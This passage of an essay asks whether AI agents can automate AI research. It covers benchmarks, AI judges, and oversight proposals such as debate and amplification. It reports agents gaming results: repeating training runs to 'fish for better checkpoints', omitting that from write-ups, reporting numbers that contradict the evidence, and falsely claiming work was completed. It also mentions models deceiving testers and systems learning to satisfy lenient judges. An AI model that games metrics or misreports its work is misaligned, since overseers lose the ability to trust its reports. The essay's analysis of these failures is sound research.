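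Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that a computer could score with little noise, typically in under ten minutes. To find out how much this helped, they withheld the scores and the scoring data on four of the tasks:

| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

This comes closer than the other studies to isolating the effect of checking, since the tasks and models stayed the same. But with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score, so the test also doesn't show how much people would lose without it. In almost every run, the models tried to make up for the missing score by building their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training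 data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

### A score that stops measuring the method

A score was not enough when the task was to invent a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to improve the later stages of a language model's training. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method developed by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced that method.

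Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers accounted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the better results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Suppose a method has no effect, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will typically score about 1.5 points above the true average. Even if the computer measures every run correctly, the best score will be misleading. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A training procedure that rewarded the highest reported score would have encouraged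 this.

Two newer models still fell short of the human method's results, even though their training data probably included it. Carrying out a known idea was therefore also difficult. Each trial in this kind of research is a training run, which takes far more compute than a game of Go, so the models could not run many.

### AI research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers and were the main question of each, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting changes in tables of data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a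 conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering and proposed hypotheses similar to the authors' own early ideas, but they soon dropped these hypotheses after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The two papers received a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both agents had spent less than half of their budget for model use.

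The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and raised many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One of the external AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model that could reliably judge research might drive quick progress if developers used it as a training signal. They can't say whether the AI reviewers were that good, because both papers were poor, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents' trust in the lenient reviewer suggests a risk that a system trained against such judges would learn to satisfy the easiest one.

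Human reviewers would be a noisy substitute. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. Both times, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems, and a larger study, *Into the Unknown* (2026), found worse ones in 135 submissions by nine agents on 15 open research problems. Of these, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 falsely described some of the work as completed.

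These results may date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Still, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. The six included the two strongest public models of November 2026.

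### A quarter of the work at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). That figure measures something different from the agents' failures, so it doesn't necessarily contradict them.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation from 0 to 5. Claude "leads" at level 4, where it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level was under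 1% in February. No work reached level 5, where AI works without people.

An agent can lead a task without having chosen the research question or decided whether the answer matters. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did well at the engineering. The 26% figure depends on a Claude model's assessment of Claude's work, so it has the same weakness as other results that rely on an AI judge.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that automating only part of research limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI makes 80% of the work a hundred times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of what it was, so research is only about 4.8 times faster. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the Kirgis study, expect quick gains on checkable goals such as efficiency but doubt that these alone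 will lead to explosive progress. They acknowledge that they were already known for a position in this debate. An opponent could reply that the slow part may shrink as models improve, and their study of two papers can't show how fast.

### Judging alignment research

Some alignment research can be scored, for example by counting how often a model complies with harmful requests. It is harder to test whether a model is deceiving its testers, because a model that deceives them well will pass. Other questions are about systems that don't exist yet.

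*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for safety research. There were no correct answers to compare with, so the study used the preferences of experienced researchers. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% at first. It rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and the study kept only judgments made with strong confidence. Also requiring a clear difference in scores left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of these pairs, and most models were close to chance.

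The benchmark leaves out the proposals that researchers found hardest to compare, so a judge trained on such preferences would have little guidance on disputed cases, where people might most want help. A LessWrong post about *TASTE* also leaves open how well a model's taste on checkable problems would carry over to these questions. If it carries over well, training on proofs and programs could also help with alignment research. Otherwise, AI systems may become much faster at making models more capable than at establishing whether they are safe.

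A judge can also learn from institutions' past decisions. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models on journals' publication decisions and tested them on management research pitches. The trained models showed judgment that the researchers did not find in human experts or in eleven leading models, which barely beat chance. But journals can favour fashionable or familiar work, so a research system trained to score well with such a judge would learn to write what journals accept, whether or not it was right.

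### Learning from consequences, and the limits of competition

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who published TD(λ), argue that a system that learns from people's opinions cannot discover ideas that those people fail to appreciate. They concede that AlphaZero and similar programs solved closed problems with precisely defined rewards, and that this approach did not carry over to open-ended problems with many vague ones. They propose replacing much human judgment with measured results, such as exam marks, a patient's heart rate or the strength of a new material, which AI agents would learn from as they act in the world over long periods. A user would state a goal in words, the system would choose measurements that match it, and the user's feedback would correct the choice.

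In early 2026, Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build systems that learn from their own experience.

This proposal works better in a materials laboratory than for judging whether a theory is important. A laboratory can measure a metal's strength without relying on human judgment, though each measurement takes time. A theory's importance may become clear only after decades. With a dangerous AI system, researchers need to prevent the most important consequence, so they can't let it happen in order to measure it. Relying on user feedback also makes a human the judge again, and the system might learn to influence the user instead of achieving the goal.

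Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a different limit in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He considered self-play between competing agents too narrow because it mainly teaches skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. Self-play had interested him because it uses computing power to train models without needing data, and he thought it had found a place in other forms, such as debate and systems in which one model looks for mistakes in another's work.

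Sutskever's criticism applies well to Diplomacy and StarCraft, but less well to theorem proving, where the proposer's problems teach mathematics rather than ways to defeat the proposer. How broadly a system learns probably depends more on its tasks than on whether training involves competition.

### What AlphaGo Zero showed about rapid self-improvement

In a 2008 debate, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a single AI project could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. The economist Robin Hanson instead expected progress to come from many separate innovations and a large stock of accumulated knowledge, spread over many organisations.

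Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had made the program stronger by discarding centuries of human Go knowledge. He took this as evidence that human knowledge is less of an obstacle to rapid progress than Hanson believed. The program was also simple, and a single laboratory had built it without assembling components from a wide market.

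Hanson replied in *What Evidence in AlphaGo Zero?* that one large advance in a narrow task is weak evidence of the usual size of innovations. One team could overtake the world only if its methods were far better than everyone else's across a wide range of tasks.

Later results support parts of both positions. AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi showed that the method was not specific to Go, and the systems that have since solved famous mathematical problems show that AI can advance suddenly in a whole field. But self-play without human games did badly in seven-player Diplomacy, where knowledge of human conventions helps a great deal. DeepMind's lead in Go was also short, since volunteers and other companies soon built strong programs with the same method.

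AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about recursive self-improvement in particular. Its training made it better at Go but not at designing learning algorithms. Recursive self-improvement would require the task to be AI research, and the program would need some way to tell good research from bad.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one way to supply the missing judge in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They suggested training models by self-play on a game of argument:

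1. Two copies of a model give different answers to a question.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which each can support its own answer or attack the other.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. Training makes each copy more likely to argue in ways that win.

The person judging may be unable to answer the question alone. Suppose one copy presents an argument with 1,000 steps, divided into ten parts, each with ten sections of ten steps. The other copy names the part that contains an error, then the section, then the step. After these three exchanges, the judge has to check only one step. Because the game is zero-sum, neither copy gains by letting the other's mistake pass.

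Irving and colleagues compared debate with a result in the theory of computation. A judge who can check only short proofs can settle problems in the class NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes.

"AI Safety via Debate" proposes using self-play to train agents to debate each other before a judge, and tests the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing them, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

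Later experiments used language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and model judges chose it 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained debaters by self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). On a similar task, the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points as the debaters became better at winning. It did not rise when the researchers trained a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent, which suggests that the opponent mattered.

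The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers, which they needed to score the judges. The debaters' main advantage was that they could read a text the judge couldn't. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate helped in that situation but had mixed results on tasks where the debaters were simply more capable than the judge. Judging whether an AI system is safe is more like those tasks.

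Debate also depends on the honest copy's ability to find the error. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty in 2020, after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can give a long argument that contains a mistake without knowing where the mistake is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to identify the faulty step, so the judge sees a long series of plausible steps and no specific objection.

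KataGo and its copies shared a blind spot for years. Two copies of a debating model might likewise overlook the same flaw in an argument, in which case neither would point it out to the judge.

### Amplification

Christiano's other proposal takes AlphaGo Zero's search as its model. In a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo Zero and Capability Amplification*, he proposed training a model much as AlphaGo Zero's network learns from its search, but with a person in place of the search:

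| | AlphaGo Zero | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast version | The network | A model that answers questions |
| Slow, stronger version | Tree search guided by the network | A person who splits up a question and gives the parts to copies of the model |
| What the fast version learns to match | The search's choice of moves | The person's combined answer |
| Independent check | Who won the game | None |

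To decide whether a large program is secure, for instance, a person might ask one copy of the model what each part does, other copies whether each part can fail, and another copy what each failure would cause. The person would combine the answers, and the model would learn to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, its copies could handle harder parts. The person would never have to judge a question much harder than the ones the model could already answer.

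The difference in the last row of the table is serious. The result of a game could correct mistakes that AlphaGo Zero's search had missed, but amplification has no such result to learn from, so mistakes can accumulate. If an answer depends on 100 smaller answers, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, all of them will be right only about 37% of the time. The person would therefore need ways to cross-check the smaller answers, and the model would have to keep answering honestly as it became more capable.

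Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (2018) on five algorithmic problems, including finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned to solve them without seeing correct answers to the full problems, and needed only moderately more training than a model that did see them. But a simple program that always split the problems correctly took the person's place, so the experiment did not show whether people can divide a question, such as whether an AI system is safe, into parts that they and the model can answer.
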